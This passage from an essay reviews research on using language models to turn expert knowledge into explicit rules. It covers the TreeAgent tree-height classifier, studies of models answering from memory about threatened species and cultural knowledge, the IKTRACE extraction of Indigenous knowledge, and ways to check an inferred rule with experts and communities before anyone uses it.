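*TreeAgent* starts from a rule that an expert has already stated, and automates the programming. Its task is to explain why measurements of a tree's height disagree. There are three measurements: one by a field crew, one from the points of an airborne laser scan, and one from a height map made from those points. An expert takes three to five minutes to give each tree one of seven labels:

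- The field measurement is too low.
- The field measurement is too high.
- The map is too high because of a taller neighbour.
- The map is too low, but the laser points are right.
- The map and the laser points are both too low.
- The measurements agree.
- The cause is unknown.

The expert describes the procedure in ordinary prose, and a language model translates it into a flow chart. The chart may contain only numerical comparisons, two questions about images, and the seven labels. A checking program rejects any chart that contains anything else or lacks a branch for "yes" or "no". This guarantees that the chart is complete, but not that it matches what the expert meant. A vision-language model answers each question about an image three times, and the system uses the majority answer.

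LightGBM, which combines many small decision trees, scored 36.2 per cent against TreeAgent's 67.6. The paper calls LightGBM tuned, although the researchers set its parameters by hand because they had so few examples. They trained it on 136 trees in Florida and tested it on 147 in Washington and Arizona. In a separate test that mixed trees from all three sites, its score rose to about 45 per cent. The comparison also favours TreeAgent because the expert had labelled the test trees with the same tolerance that the researchers put in TreeAgent's rule, while LightGBM had to infer everything from examples. The result is good evidence that a stated rule is valuable when examples are scarce, but it doesn't show that a program can find a rule nobody has stated.

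TreeAgent's score also depended heavily on one phrase. The expert treated measurements as equal if they differed by at most 2 per cent of the tree's height. Three other readings of this tolerance scored between 21.9 and 35.2 per cent, no better than LightGBM. One mistakenly used 2 per cent of the treetop's elevation above sea level, which for a 20 m tree on ground at 380 m allows a difference of 8 m instead of 40 cm. Another changed only "at most" to "less than", yet the score fell to 35.2 per cent. A drop that large is odd, since few trees should differ by exactly 2 per cent, and the translation may have changed something else.

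Most of the errors came from the images. In a separate test on 50 trees, the vision-language model found all 22 crowns that overlapped a neighbour's, but it also reported overlap for 21 of the 28 that did not. With more detailed instructions, it gave 17 false alarms but missed two real overlaps. Stronger models have come out since and may read laser images better. Until someone tests them, a thinning program that relied on such a model to detect competitors could mark many harmless neighbours for felling.

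### Models that interview experts and read the literature

Language models can also help with elicitation. *Data Therapist* (2025) describes a system that questions experts in a structured conversation about what they know of their data, and *Leveraging Large Language Models for Tacit Knowledge Discovery in Organizational Contexts* (2025) applies language models to knowledge spread across an organisation's employees. Neither concerns forests, but a similar system could have immediately asked Walker's farmers whether orange caterpillars always make livestock sick. It could also suggest a plausible cause to a farmer who has never thought about one. She may accept it, and the knowledge base would then attribute it to her.

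Other projects use language models to turn published texts into structured knowledge. In *From Articles to Canopies*, Romaszewski, Kopeć and colleagues (2026) used one to compile a table of how likely tree species are to grow together. Earlier researchers had written such rules by hand from field surveys, at considerable cost. An expert assessment found the table broadly consistent with the ecology of the region's forests. Romaszewski and colleagues used the table to help choose which unlabelled trees to add to the training data of a program that identifies species from the air. The added trees improved the program's score by 2.0 and 3.7 points in two Polish forests, but they warn against crediting the table alone.

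This is a fairly safe use, because the table only makes some labels more plausible than others and an expert can inspect every value. *AgriPestDatabase-v1.0* (2026) also used expert review. It compiled reports on nine pest species from databases and papers, and had a specialist review them before it trained a small language model for farmers with poor internet access.

Errors were much larger when models had to answer from memory. Uryu (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for IUCN Red List Species Information*, tested five models on 21,955 species from the main international list of threatened species. The models classified species correctly 94.9 per cent of the time but gave the right conservation status for only 27.2 per cent. They also named an average of 1.7 false threats per species, and did better on vertebrates than on invertebrates. Uryu suggests that the models' architecture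 limits their reasoning, but the test can't establish this. It covered models from mid-2025, excluded reasoning models and allowed no web search. Even so, the results show that a model's accuracy in classifying species is poor evidence of its judgement about them.

### Invented reasons and missing practice

A language model can easily supply a reason for a rule that has none on record. If someone asks why rule A spares oaks, it might answer that oaks support many insects. This is true, but the forester may have spared tree 1 because a sawmill will pay more for it in ten years. Like other explanations written after a decision, the answer can sound right even if it was not the forester's reason. Users who believe it may later keep oaks that the forester would have felled once they were ready for sale.

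Published accounts can also take the place of living practice. In *TALES* (2025), 108 people from 71 regions of India examined stories that six language models had written about their cultures. Misrepresentations were common, and worse in Indian languages and for lesser-known regions. Yet the models answered direct questions about the same cultural knowledge surprisingly well. A community that tested a model only on facts might therefore approve it, then find that the rules it drafted misrepresented how people live.

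Reviewers from outside a community may not notice when a model misrepresents its knowledge. *Whose Knowledge Counts? (2026)*, which describes work with educators in Hawai‘i, reports that models mistranslate traditional stories and omit a letter of the Hawaiian alphabet. It also reports that auditors who lack the relevant lived experience or cultural knowledge often miss harms.

Azin, Caudill and colleagues (2026), in *IKTRACE*, examined how academic literature represents Indigenous knowledge in the Canadian Arctic. They worked with Inuit partners to define nine domains, including governance, food, health and land, then searched 417 documents totalling about 31,000 pages. The documents came from a wildlife genetics project and a government programme on contaminants. Both subjects matter to northern communities, but a model trained on this collection would have much more information about contaminated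 food than about, for example, how to teach a child to hunt.

The software was good at finding names and terms. It extracted more than 100,000, and an expert reviewed a fifth of them and accepted 94.87 per cent of that sample. It was less reliable at categorising passages by meaning. Three experts checked 105 passages and judged that it had put 68 (65 per cent) in the right category. With only 105 passages, the true figure could plausibly be from 55 to 75 per cent. Azin and colleagues also found invented or misattributed relationships in the output of a language model they used.

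These figures measure the accuracy of the extracted items, not how much knowledge the search missed. Azin and colleagues also built categories to detect whether texts treat communities as active contributors or passive subjects, but they do not report how often each occurs. They deliberately left out sacred and undocumented knowledge. A gap in the literature may mean that nobody asked or that a community declined to publish. A language model that fills the gap with a plausible rule may therefore override a community's refusal. The reviewers were researchers who work closely with communities, but the communities themselves have yet to review the work.

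### Checking a rule before anyone uses it

Researchers can test an inferred rule by asking an expert to judge trees on which it and a rival rule disagree. A researcher could find 20 beeches that rule A would fell and rule B would spare, or the reverse, and have a forester mark them without seeing either rule. If she agrees with rule A on 15 or more, chance is an unlikely explanation, because random marking would produce that result only about 2 per cent of the time. If her choices split evenly between the rules, she may be using some other criterion, and the researcher should ask her about individual trees before collecting more data. The researcher should also test the rule on a stand that was not used to infer it, and compare it with a simple alternative, such as the spacing advice in a handbook.

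In a rule drafted from texts, every condition and reason should link to the passage or interview it came from, so that a reviewer can reject anything without a source. Experts should then try several wordings on borderline cases, given how much one phrase changed TreeAgent's results.

When a rule encodes community knowledge, people who live by the practice have to review the rule in use, in their own language, on cases they choose. They can say whether it fits what people do now, whether the reason is theirs, and whether the rule should exist at all. They need to see it before developers train a model on it, because deleting an entry from a knowledge base is much easier than removing its influence from a trained model. Azin and colleagues report that the Algonquian Dictionaries Project, which documents Indigenous languages in Canada, has had to demand that AI repositories delete data taken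 from it improperly.
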